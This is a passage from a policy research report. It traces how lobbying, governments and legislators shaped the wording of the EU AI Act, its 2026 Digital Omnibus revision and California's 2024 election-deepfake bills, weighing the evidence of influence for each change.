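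The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, has claimed credit. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, it says that it joined the drafting process, found the problems in the first draft and "fixed them". The group may be exaggerating, but its request was narrow and technical, and the third draft granted it almost exactly, which is moderate evidence for the claim. Other open-source groups knew about the same problem, so several of them probably share the credit.

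The final Code reversed a small part of the copyright concession. Open-source developers don't have to change their licenses, but they must warn users in the model's documentation that copyright-infringing uses are prohibited. Copyright holders had little reason to object to this requirement.

The experts also changed which systemic risks developers had to assess. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and left four on the main list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The change was significant because the December 2023 compromise had named "harmful bias and discrimination" among the possible systemic risks.

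In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the law protested that the new draft made optional what they had meant to be mandatory. The final Code kept the four main risks but told developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for other risks. The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act endorsed the final Code. They included Brando Benifei, one of the law's two lead negotiators.

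## The EU AI Act's definition of high-risk systems: amendments signed by legislators

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which systems count as "high-risk" and so must meet the Act's strict requirements. A company whose product falls outside Article 6 avoids all of them, so changing a few words of the article may benefit the company more than changing any single requirement.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a system was high-risk if its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intended it for a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit or deciding who gets welfare benefits. (A separate test covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.) The proposal made no exception for minor tools, so a program that only sorted job applications into folders could have faced the same rules as one that ranked the applicants.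 Later drafts let providers exempt some of their own systems. Members of the European Parliament also tabled thousands of signed amendments to the Act, so this case, unlike most of the others, links particular wording to named legislators.

### How the exemption took shape

The Council wrote the first version of the exemption, which a Euractiv report quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* credits to the Czech presidency of 2022. Under the Council's general approach of that December, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to a human decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that classification would also depend on how much the output mattered to the decision. The Council's examples of accessory output were document management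 and translation for information.

A 2022 Council of the EU working paper contains a marked-up version of this clause that shows both "unless" and "if". With "if", someone has to show that a system's output is important before the system counts as high-risk, whereas "unless" makes high-risk status the default and leaves the provider to justify an exception. The general approach used the stricter wording, "unless".

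Parliament's position of June 2023 instead treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider who thought its system did not pose such a risk would have to notify a regulator, perhaps with a one-page summary, and the regulator would have three months to object. The provider could start selling the system during those three months, but would risk a fine if it did so and had misclassified the system.

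The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency dated September 25, sets the three institutions' versions side by side and adds a draft compromise. The table summarizes them and the final law.

| Text | When a listed system is exempt | Check on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Never | None needed |
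| Council, December 2022 | Its output is purely accessory and so unlikely to cause significant risk | Commission rules would define "purely accessory" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | Notice to a regulator, which has three months to object |
| Draft compromise, September 2023 | It meets one of three conditions and does not profile people | Written assessment and registration |
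| Final law, 2024 | It poses no significant risk, meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | Written assessment and registration |

The rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people probably grew out of the text of the Council, which represents national governments. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, finances or behavior, so the rule covers most software that ranks applicants or scores borrowers. Parliament's version of Article 6 didn't mention profiling, but the Council wrote in its explanatory text that such information "should not typically be considered of accessory nature". The draft compromise turned this presumption into a firm rule, although the note doesn't show who wanted it made absolute.

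The draft compromise dropped Parliament's system of prior notice. Providers would instead document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database with a short summary of that reasoning, and give regulators the documentation on request. Regulators could fine a provider that had misclassified a system to get around the rules.

According to the Spanish presidency, Parliament also wanted to loosen the three conditions to give providers more freedom. This is surprising, since Parliament's position had put providers under closer supervision than the draft did. The presidency may have simplified Parliament's demand, because it was asking governments for room to make concessions. But the later changes fit its account. The September draft exempted a "narrow procedural task of low complexity", and the final law dropped "of low complexity" and added a fourth condition. This is moderate evidence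 that Parliament's negotiators widened the exemption.

Under the final Article 6(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a listed system that poses no significant risk is exempt if it does any one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
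- does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

*EU AI Act Part 3*, a guide by the software vendor Airia, points out that none of the four overrides the rule on profiling. The EU's 2026 revision of the Act reopened the registration duty and the start dates of the high-risk rules.

The Commission had until February 2, 2026, to publish guidelines on how to apply these conditions. It published a draft in May 2026 and took comments until June 23, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). A company that failed to change the wording of Article 6 could still try to influence what "narrow procedural task" means in practice.

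### Reasons and origins in the Council's note

The list of high-risk uses in the Council's general approach had exempted small companies' systems for scoring credit and for pricing life and health insurance. In the September note, the presidency proposed dropping both exemptions "in the spirit of compromise", and added that the potential harm to people's rights didn't depend on the size of the company. This is strong evidence that small companies lost the exemptions because the Council was bargaining with Parliament.

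The note also labels many agreed lines with a "text origin". For example, it attributes the entry on software that watches students for cheating during exams to Parliament, and the heading on critical infrastructure to the Council. These labels reduce the need to compare drafts, but they identify only the institution. The draft compromise on Article 6 has no such labels.

### The objections of autumn 2023

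In a statement with 118 organizations on September 7, 2023, AlgorithmWatch urged legislators to restore the Commission's original wording. The statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), said that "Big Tech and other industry players" had lobbied for the exemption. Amnesty International (2023) published the same text, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

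AlgorithmWatch names no company or lobbying paper on its page. The exemption suited industry, but that alone is weak evidence of influence. It is also plausible that governments and members of Parliament simply moved a limit from the Commission's proposal into a binding article. The Commission had already written in recital 27 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) that high-risk status should be limited to systems with "a significant harmful impact".

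The statement also said that a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. That overstated companies' freedom under Parliament's version, in which a regulator could object. The phrase better fits the draft that the Spanish presidency circulated later that month, under which no regulator would review a provider's decision before the product went on sale.

Parliament's legal office also criticized the exemption, partly because it would create legal uncertainty, Euractiv reported in October. Schmalenberger asked Parliament for the opinion, as described in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023). Parliament replied that its Legal Service had written no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, dated October 13. Parliament then published the non-paper. Many accounts call it an opinion,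 which makes it sound more official than it was.

The timing shows that these objections had little effect on the main question. Negotiators failed to agree on the exemption on October 2 and 3, according to a second Council note with the same title, dated October 17. Leading members of Parliament then revised the text but largely kept the exemption "despite legal concerns", as Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* put it. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reports that negotiators agreed on wording for Article 6 at the next trilogue, on October 24. Parliament registered Schmalenberger's request two days later, so the public got the lawyers' paper too late to use it in that debate.

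The campaigners did not get the exemption removed. The final law contains safeguards, but the most important one, on profiling, built on the Council's text of the previous December, and the campaigners had asked for something else. There is therefore only weak evidence that their statement produced any of these safeguards.

### More than 3,000 signed amendments

Members of Parliament had already tabled their amendments by the time the Czech presidency took over in July 2022. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) counted more than 3,300 in the two lead committees, while Agence Europe reported "some 3,000". Both figures can be right, because the numbering seems to include about 310 amendments from the two rapporteurs' draft report. If the last number is just above 3,300, other members tabled about 3,000. Committees that only gave opinions on the Act, such as Legal Affairs and Transport, considered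 separate sets.

The website Parltrack sorts the amendments by member. It lists 491 for Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat; 363 for Svenja Hahn, a German liberal (*363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*); and 361 for Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Adding these numbers together would count some amendments more than once, because members often sign jointly. Amendments 311 and 348, for example, appear on both Hahn's page and Tudorache's. Tudorache was also one of the two rapporteurs, so he helped decide what happened to amendments he had signed.

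The format of these lists can mislead readers and software. When Hahn proposed to delete recital 19, which described exceptions to a ban on police use of live facial recognition, Parltrack printed the whole recital with the word "deleted" at the end. A program that searches for matching text could therefore attribute to Hahn the exceptions she wanted to remove. Similarly, amendment 527 contains the phrase "significant harmful impact", which resembles Parliament's later test for high-risk systems, but the phrase was the Commission's and the signatory had added only a reference to EU values.

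An amendment may match Parliament's text without having influenced it. Voss and Hahn, from different political groups, each proposed the line "Having regard to the opinion of the European Central Bank", which became the first amendment in Parliament's June 2023 position. In a simple tally of matches, this would count as a success for both of them, but EU laws routinely cite such opinions, so Parliament would probably have added the line anyway.

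### Comparing amendments with earlier documents

One amendment to Article 6 itself, tabled in the Transport Committee in May 2022, would have added a paragraph on systems that create high risks "when combined", but Parliament's position has no such paragraph. The five amendments in the table concern the recitals that explain the high-risk rules and related duties. Four come from a Legal Affairs document, European Parliament (2022), and the last from the lead committees.

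| Amendment | Signatories and political group | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | Emmanuel Maurel (The Left) | Makes AI for migration and asylum decisions "prohibited" instead of "high-risk" |
| 389 | Gilles Lebreton, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gunnar Beck (Identity and Democracy, far right) | Gives member states control over high-risk systems and their data |
| 391 | Ibán García del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (Socialists and Democrats, center-left) | Ties requirements to a system's "purpose" instead of its "intended purpose" |
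| 395 | The same four members | Extends transparency duties to general-purpose systems with high-risk uses "not forbidden by their developer" |
| 404 | Svenja Hahn (Renew Europe, liberal) | Limits the duties of general-purpose developers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Hahn's amendment has the clearest source. Its description of general-purpose systems, with examples from "image/speech recognition" to "question answering, translation etc.," is nearly the same as the one in the Slovenian presidency's draft of November 2021, though Hahn's version kept a few duties where that draft had none. The shared wording points to the Council's draft as the source but doesn't rule out that a company suggested copying it. Someone who compared the amendment only with papers from Google and Microsoft might conclude that it came from them, because they favored a similar policy.

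Amendment 395, signed by center-left members, dates from March 2022. Two months later, the French presidency's draft contained Article 4c, which exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses. CCIA Europe (2023), the European branch of a technology trade group, asked legislators in July 2023 to keep that exemption. A comparison of its paper with the Council's text would find a close match, but the paper came more than a year after the article. The amendment shows that center-left members had considered a similar limit before the French draft, but it is only weak evidence that the French presidency got the idea from them, because any lawyer might think of such a limit.

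In November 2021, more than 100 civil society organizations called for bans on several uses of AI, including profiling in immigration enforcement that restricts the right to seek asylum. Maurel's later amendment also sought a ban, but it covered more systems. It only replaced "high-risk" with "prohibited", so it has no distinctive wording to match to the organizations' request. A member from a left-wing group could easily have reached this position independently, so the evidence of influence is weak. The final law still treats most of the systems the amendment covered as high-risk.

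The far-right members' own politics explain their amendments better than lobbying does. They added the same demand for national control to three recitals, on migration, the general requirements and documentation. The signatures are useful here because they link this repeated demand to a group known for defending national sovereignty.

Amendment 391 deleted the word "intended", along with a closing phrase about restrictions on trade. Deleting "intended" could have made it harder for a company to avoid duties by describing its product narrowly, but text reuse methods would not detect the change. The final law still refers to a system's "intended purpose".

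### What the signatures leave out

The signatures on an amendment show who sponsored it, but a lobbyist may have written the text, as LobbyPlag found with the data protection amendments. None of the five amendments in the table includes a stated reason.

The Legal Affairs document records the language in which members submitted each amendment. Maurel and the far-right members used French, while the four center-left members, from Spain, Germany and Portugal, used English. An outside group may have supplied an English draft, but English is also the obvious working language for members from three countries, so its use is barely evidence of outside drafting.

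The signatures also disappear before the most important stage. The European Parliament's *DRAFT Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), dated May 9, lists only the two rapporteurs' names at the top. To learn why legislators chose "significant risk" over other tests, a researcher would need the drafts and notes from the political groups' private meetings. The trilogues then changed Parliament's wording again, and the text that Parliament adopted in March 2024 formally replaced its earlier position.

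*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using software to match lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments. The software looked for texts with similar meanings or texts where one statement implied another, so it could find links even when a member had not copied a lobbyist's words. No official list of true links exists, so the researchers checked their results against outside signs of a connection, such as retweets. Their best method scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

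The amendments in that study came from the parliamentary term that ended in 2019, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and nobody seems to have published a similar study of the Act. The data included 104,996 amendments to 347 laws, but the researchers summarized only 88,853, leaving out those that deleted an entire article. The links are only similarities between positions, so they can't show whether a lobby group persuaded a member.

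## The 2026 revision of the EU AI Act: written comments from named governments

The drafts of the original AI Act rarely show which government wanted a change, but the record of the Act's first revision is much more open. The Commission proposed the revision, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025, to simplify the Act and postpone some of its rules. The Council's file on it includes governments' written comments on the drafts, arranged clause by clause under each country's name.

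Cyprus took over the presidency in January 2026 and wrote three compromise texts by early March. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on March 13. Negotiators reached a deal with Parliament on May 7, and Parliament approved it on June 16, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The revision took effect on July 27, six days before the first of the postponed rules was due to start.

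The most useful document in the file is the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compiles comments from 21 governments on the second Cypriot draft. Comments were due by February 26 and the third draft followed on March 6, so a reader can check whether it adopted a government's request. The presidency also wrote a note with each draft that listed the changes and often gave the reasons for them.

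The governments wrote these comments for other officials, so the reasons they gave are somewhat more believable than those in a press release. But they were still bargaining, and they seldom said which companies or groups had lobbied them. Six governments, including Cyprus, don't appear in the compilation, and their silence doesn't show that they agreed.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed delaying the Annex III rules until six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or until December 2, 2027,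 at the latest. The rules for products would start twelve months after that confirmation, or on August 2, 2028, at the latest.

In July 2025, before the Commission proposed a delay, dozens of European firms, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause in an open letter. The Commission's proposal delayed the rules by up to 16 months for Annex III systems and up to 12 months for products. This is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because the missing standards were a good reason for a delay even without it.

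Governments then changed how the delay would work. In December 2025, Denmark, which held the presidency before Cyprus, asked them whether they supported the Commission's mechanism, wanted a bigger role in it, or preferred dates that didn't depend on standards. Bulgaria chose a bigger role for governments, according to its answers in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Others evidently doubted the mechanism itself, since the Commission's slides for the same meeting, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), addressed why it had not simply moved the dates.

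The first Cypriot draft dropped the mechanism and made the two latest possible dates the only dates. The presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) that this was for "legal certainty and predictability for the market". Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reported that the presidency had based the draft on feedback from member states. That is good evidence that governments as a group caused the change, but not of which ones. Denmark and Ireland praised fixed dates in February, after the presidency had adopted them.

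Replacing the flexible dates with fixed ones could only lengthen the delay. If the Commission had confirmed on January 2, 2027, that the standards were ready, the Annex III rules would have started on July 2, five months earlier than under the fixed date. A coder should record the change as a further weakening, even though governments presented it as a way to provide certainty. The final law has the same two dates, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

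### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the original Act required every company that provides or uses AI systems to make sure its staff understood AI well enough for their work. The Commission proposed to remove this duty. Instead, it and national governments would "encourage" companies to train people. It said that stakeholders had found a single rule for everyone unsuitable, and that the duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies.

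The first Cypriot draft kept the Commission's approach but gave the AI Board, in which national governments sit, the task of recommending non-binding goals. The second draft added that companies that provide or use high-risk systems still had training duties under other articles. The presidency called this a clarification in a second note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). The addition restored nothing that the Commission had removed, since those duties were already in the Act.

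Several governments wanted more than a clarification:

- Estonia and Slovenia wanted companies to keep a binding duty.
- Austria wanted the new paragraph to spell out what companies using or providing high-risk systems had to do.
- Belgium insisted on "shared responsibility".
- Portugal asked for common guidance and some form of supervision.

Germany wanted the opposite. It wrote that the old duty had caused too much uncertainty among businesses, and suggested a recital and free online courses. Spain had no objection to the draft.

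The presidency listed no change to the literacy article in its third draft, so Estonia, Slovenia and Austria apparently gained nothing from this round. Literacy was not among the five topics still in dispute with Parliament at the end of April, so negotiators had settled it by then.

The comments do little to explain why the Commission wanted to drop the duty. If business groups persuaded it to, they did so before November 2025, and the governments' comments would not show it.

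### Registration of systems that providers exempt themselves

Under the original Act, providers that used Article 6 to exempt their own systems had to document their reasoning and register the systems in an EU database. The Commission proposed to keep the documentation but abolish the registration.

The first Cypriot draft restored registration in a shorter form. Providers would no longer have to summarise why they considered a system exempt, or list the countries where they offered it. The database would therefore show that a provider had exempted a system but not why, so a regulator would have to ask the provider.

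The February comments show governments pulling this compromise in both directions:

| Government | Request |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Abolish registration, and the duty to document the assessment too |
| France | Return to the Commission's text, without registration |
| Estonia | Accepts abolition in principle, but suggests simplified registration as a safeguard |
| Germany | Keep registration and add clear guidance for users of the database |
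| Ireland | Accept the shorter form, but include the countries |
| Italy | Keep the summary of reasons and, for most systems, the countries |

France complained that the draft forced providers to document their assessments and asked for the Commission's version instead, but that version had the same documentation duty. Sweden noticed this and asked to remove both duties.

Germany wrote that without the database, authorities would lack clear information about which potentially high-risk systems were in use, and that registering took little effort compared with the assessment. Italy said that officials needed the summary to decide which companies to investigate first.

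The presidency made no changes to the registration duty in its third draft. Parliament also restored the duty, and the final law keeps it with simplified content, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the deal. There is strong evidence that governments and Parliament together saved the duty, since both put it back after the Commission had removed it, but no single government can be credited with saving it.

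Outside groups also objected. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that ending registration would remove public accountability. But the paper dates from February, after the presidency had restored registration in January, so it cannot explain the Council's change. AK Europa may still have made the same point to officials earlier.

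### Requests that the third draft granted

The third draft did not change the literacy and registration provisions, but it made many smaller changes. The table compares some of the February requests with the presidency's list of changes, which appears in a third note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). The table uses the same labels as those for the California bills. "Refused" here means that the list contains no such change, though such lists can be incomplete, as the one for SB 53 was.

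| Request in February | Governments | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Give countries until December 2, 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes (supervised programs for testing new AI) | Hungary, Italy | Adopted |
| Specify which points of Annex VII apply when someone checks AI in products | Spain | Adopted |
| Make clear that countries may impose administrative fines for any breach of the Act | France | Adopted |
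| Give examples of ordinary AI systems whose bias might justify using sensitive personal data | Belgium, Ireland | Adopted |
| Publish guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they start | Denmark | Partly |
| Drop the six-month grace period for marking AI-generated content | Poland | Refused |
| Raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk to 10²⁶ operations | France | Refused |

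The evidence of influence is strongest for Spain's request. The second draft could have been read as applying all of Annex VII, which sets out how to check a provider's quality management and technical documents. Spain offered three alternative wordings, the third of which listed points 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, the fifth paragraph of 4.6, and 5. The presidency's next draft listed the same points. The four provisions from point 4 were already in the original Act, but Spain proposed combining them with points 3 and 5. The specific match and the short interval are strong evidence that Spain influenced the text, though only on a specialized certification clause.

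The governments' influence on the sandbox date is less clear. Hungary and Italy named the date that was chosen, December 2, 2027, and Bulgaria had already asked for an extra year. But that was also the new start date for the Annex III rules, so the sandbox date could have been chosen to match.

The idea of giving examples of biased systems came from outside the governments. Belgium and Ireland both cited a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, which had recommended such examples in January. A researcher who looked only at the governments' comments would wrongly credit the idea to the two countries.

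France's request on computing power would have restored the threshold that negotiators had lowered just before the 2023 deal. France argued that the lower threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and placed heavy duties on models without a proven systemic risk. This 2026 request does not show that France had opposed the lower threshold in 2023.

Most of the successful requests were technical and had no obvious opponents. Poland's request would have taken a benefit away from AI companies, and it failed even though Poland called the issue its "first priority" and a "red line". Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament had also wanted to shorten the grace period, to November 2, 2026. The final law still contains a grace period.

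### The dispute over industrial AI

The hardest fight was over AI built into products. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, companies have to follow both the product law and the Act's high-risk rules. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into each product law later. Moving a law from A to B therefore frees its products from the high-risk rules, at least until the EU adds equivalent requirements to that law.

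Finland's February comments are unusual because they name a lobby group. Finland wrote that Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, had proposed moving all of Section A to Section B. Finland thought this could reduce unnecessary work for companies, but warned that it would depart from the Act's single set of rules and needed discussion. Finland supported a separate Commission proposal to move the laws on medical devices.

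Germany asked for something more limited. It wanted companies to count as complying with the Act wherever a product law had specific provisions "with the same objective". Spain backed the idea, but only where the product law was at least as detailed as the Act. Germany also wanted makers of AI for machinery to meet most of the Act's quality management duties by following the Machinery Regulation. The German government said it was examining the effects on industrial companies because of "recent questions arising from the industry", which confirms that manufacturers had raised the matter with it.

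The third Cypriot draft offered these governments only guidance on how to combine the two sets of rules. Parliament then took a position much closer to Orgalim's. It demanded that all or some of the laws move to Section B, a change the center-right there had pressed for.

According to a Council of the EU note of April 30, there was "near unanimous opposition" to moving any of the laws when the governments' ambassadors met on April 22. The presidency did not name the exceptions. Germany and Finland are the most likely, given their earlier comments, although Germany had not asked for a transfer in February.

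At the trilogue on April 28, the presidency offered Parliament six other changes. One would let the Commission lift particular duties where a product law gave equal or better protection. This resembled Germany's idea, with a condition like Spain's. Another would exempt companies from examining risks "manifestly not posed" by a system's intended purpose. Germany had proposed a similar limit in February for risks to fundamental rights.

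The offer also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. Parliament had wanted to exclude features that serve only convenience, automation or optimization, unless their failure would be dangerous. The Council's position had no such clause, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*, so the change was a concession to Parliament.

Parliament turned the package down and the talks broke off. The presidency called its own offer "very generous" and wrote that Parliament had briefly seemed ready to accept it. That is one side's account, and the presidency had a reason to stress its efforts, because it was about to ask governments for permission to concede more. It gave them four options:

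- **A:** offer the same package again.
- **B:** set a deadline of August 2, 2027, for the Commission to decide which duties to switch off, and add quality management to the duties it could consider.
- **C:** do the same for many more of the duties on companies.
- **D:** move the Machinery Regulation, and no other law, to Section B.

The deal reached a week later exempted only machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The revision's title reflects this change. In April it named two laws to be amended, and by June it had added a third, the Machinery Regulation.

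Negotiators also took the deadline from options B and C. In a statement for the Council's minutes, published in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" that a fixed date would turn a continuing review into a single exercise. It is therefore very unlikely that the Commission asked for the deadline. The presidency had described the deadline in April as extra reassurance for Parliament, so there is strong evidence that Parliament's resistance produced it.

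The same statement shows another concession by the Council. In April, the Council wanted the Commission to act through implementing acts, but the statement refers to delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Parliament won the same argument over the computing thresholds in 2023.

So the Council, which had refused to move any law, accepted the transfer of one, and Parliament gave up the transfer of the other eleven in Section A. Both were under pressure to settle, because the original high-risk rules would start on August 2 if they failed to agree. The question remains open for medical device makers, because the Commission said the deal did not affect its separate proposal on their products.

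### Did manufacturers get what they asked for?

Orgalim wanted all twelve laws moved and got one, plus a procedure that may reduce duties under the others. It made a specific request before Parliament adopted its position, so the match between the two is moderate evidence that manufacturers as a group influenced Parliament's demand and, through it, the exemption for machinery.

The evidence that any one company influenced the exemption is weak. ASML and Siemens both make industrial equipment, so both stood to gain from it. But the letter ASML signed in 2025 asked for a pause, not an exemption. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, called that summer for the EU to revise its AI rules, a demand broad enough to match almost any change in industry's favor. The questions from industry that Germany mentioned could have come from Siemens or from any of hundreds of smaller machine builders.

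The choice of machinery also has an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular company. In April, the presidency had used machinery as its example of a product for which many fundamental rights would hardly matter, so if governments had to give up one law, the machinery law was among the easiest to justify giving up.

The lists of outside input that Parliament's rapporteurs must attach to their reports help only a little with such questions. A list works as a hoop test for claims about one rapporteur. A company that lobbied the rapporteur directly should be on it, so the company's absence would count against the claim much more than its presence would support it. The rapporteur compiles the list personally, and it would miss a company that worked through Orgalim, another member of Parliament or the German government, all plausible routes in this case.

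### The ban on "nudification" apps

The revision also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. A coder who classified the whole revision as a weakening because of its stated aim would miss the change.

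The usual explanation is the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X used it to generate sexualized images of real people on a large scale. In its February comments, Spain proposed a ban, called it a "red line" and gave Grok as the reason. (Spain dated the episode to December 2024, evidently meaning 2025.) France also proposed a ban but gave a legal reason, arguing that existing law mostly punished people after the harm and did not stop companies from selling the tools.

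The Grok scandal is by far the best explanation for why governments acted between November 2025 and February 2026. France's reason alone can't explain the timing, because nudification apps had circulated for years and the legal gap already existed when the Commission wrote its proposal in November.

The wording supports this explanation too. France wanted to ban systems "designed to" create such material, which would cover a nudification app but probably not a general chatbot. The draft that negotiators had provisionally agreed on by April 30 also covered any system for which such images were a foreseeable result, if the provider had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Legislators concerned only with specialized apps would have had little need for this addition, which closely fits the Grok case.

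The final ban did not adopt Spain's wording, which covered only images that caused, or were likely to cause, significant harm. France and Ireland had both asked for separate treatment of child sexual abuse material, which Spain's text lacked, so the final ban combines requests from several governments. Parliament then widened the draft by persuading the Council to remove an exclusion for conduct that other criminal laws already covered.

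Spain and France had drafted versions of the ban in February, before the trilogue, although the legal briefing on the deal describes it as new in the trilogue and absent from both institutions' negotiating positions. The presidency's list of changes for the third draft does not mention a ban, but the ambassadors had approved a version by April 22.

Some governments had reservations at first. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the rest of the revision. In its February comment, Belgium supported the aim but also did not want it to slow the talks. In June, Belgium declared that the ban had been a precondition for its support. It may have hardened its position, or it may have wanted credit for a popular measure once the result was certain. The February comment is better evidence of what Belgium would have accepted, because Belgium wrote it while the outcome was still open.

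## California's election deepfake laws: amendments made to survive in court

Legislators sometimes weaken a bill because they fear a court would otherwise strike it down. This motive is hard to separate from the influence of lobbying, because a bill's opponents often make the same legal arguments as the legislature's staff. Two 2024 California laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are a useful test because committee staff recorded a legal reason for several concessions, and a federal judge later ruled on both laws.

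AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, barred people and campaigns from distributing such content. Governor Newsom signed both on September 17, 2024. The judge had ruled against both by the end of August 2025.

### Eight amended versions of AB 2655

A California law from 2019, also by Berman, lets candidates sue people who maliciously distribute deceptive media about them shortly before an election. It expires in 2027, and AB 2655 as introduced would only have made it permanent. The March 21 text, in the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), replaced that plan with new duties for platforms with at least a million users in California. The steps in the table come from the dated history in Plural's *Defending Democracy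 from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), and the changes come from the bill's texts, committee reports and letters.

| Version | Step | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Author's amendments | Requires platforms to block or label deceptive content, and lets any Californian who reported it sue |
| April 1 | Author's amendments | Covers only content a platform "knows or should know" is deceptive, and stops listing messaging platforms |
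| April 24 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Adjusts definitions |
| May 20 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Limits private lawsuits to candidates and officials |
| June 11 | Author's amendments | Uses a simpler term for the content it covers |
| July 3 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Makes the legal concessions described below |
| August 15 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Limits the bill to elections in California |
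| August 23 | Senate floor | Requires platforms to act only on reported content, and exempts broadcasters |

The May change has the clearest link to a lobbying letter. In *AB 2655, “Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024” (Oppose)* (2024), sent on April 3, the trade group CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and two others objected that any California resident could sue. Seven weeks later, the bill allowed private lawsuits only by candidates, elected officials and elections officials, who had to prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. In a June letter with the same title, CCIA and its allies wrote that they appreciated both limits.

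This is moderate evidence that the trade groups influenced the change. But the change came out of the Appropriations Committee, and fewer possible plaintiffs would also lower the courts' costs.

Two copies of the June letter have the same date and signatories but different openings. In the copy published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), *AB 2655, “Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024” (Oppose)* (2024), the groups say they are still reviewing the latest amendments and are commenting on the May 20 text. The CCIA copy refers only to "recent amendments", so someone who had only that copy might assume that it responded to the text printed on June 11, the date of the letter.

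### The legal reasons for the July concessions

Senate Judiciary Committee staff were worried about two parts of federal law. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also overrides state laws that conflict with this protection. If a user posts a false and damaging video, the victim can usually sue the user but not the platform.

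The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech because of its content. A court can usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and is "narrowly tailored", meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary. False political speech also has some protection. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials can't win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

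The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), written for a July 2 hearing, explains why Berman had agreed to a series of amendments. The table compares the staff's reasons with the trade groups' June letter.

| Amendment | Staff's reason | Related objection in the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Stop awarding attorneys' fees to plaintiffs who win | Fees might count as liability that Section 230 forbids | None |
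| Replace "should know" with knowledge or reckless disregard | The old standard resembled negligence and fell short of the one in *Sullivan* | Platforms can't tell for certain what is fake |
| Stop requiring platforms to keep removed or labeled content for five years | The duty could conflict with people's right to have data deleted and with limits on government searches | None |
| Remove the duty to block the "sending" of content | Platforms might have to scan private messages | None |
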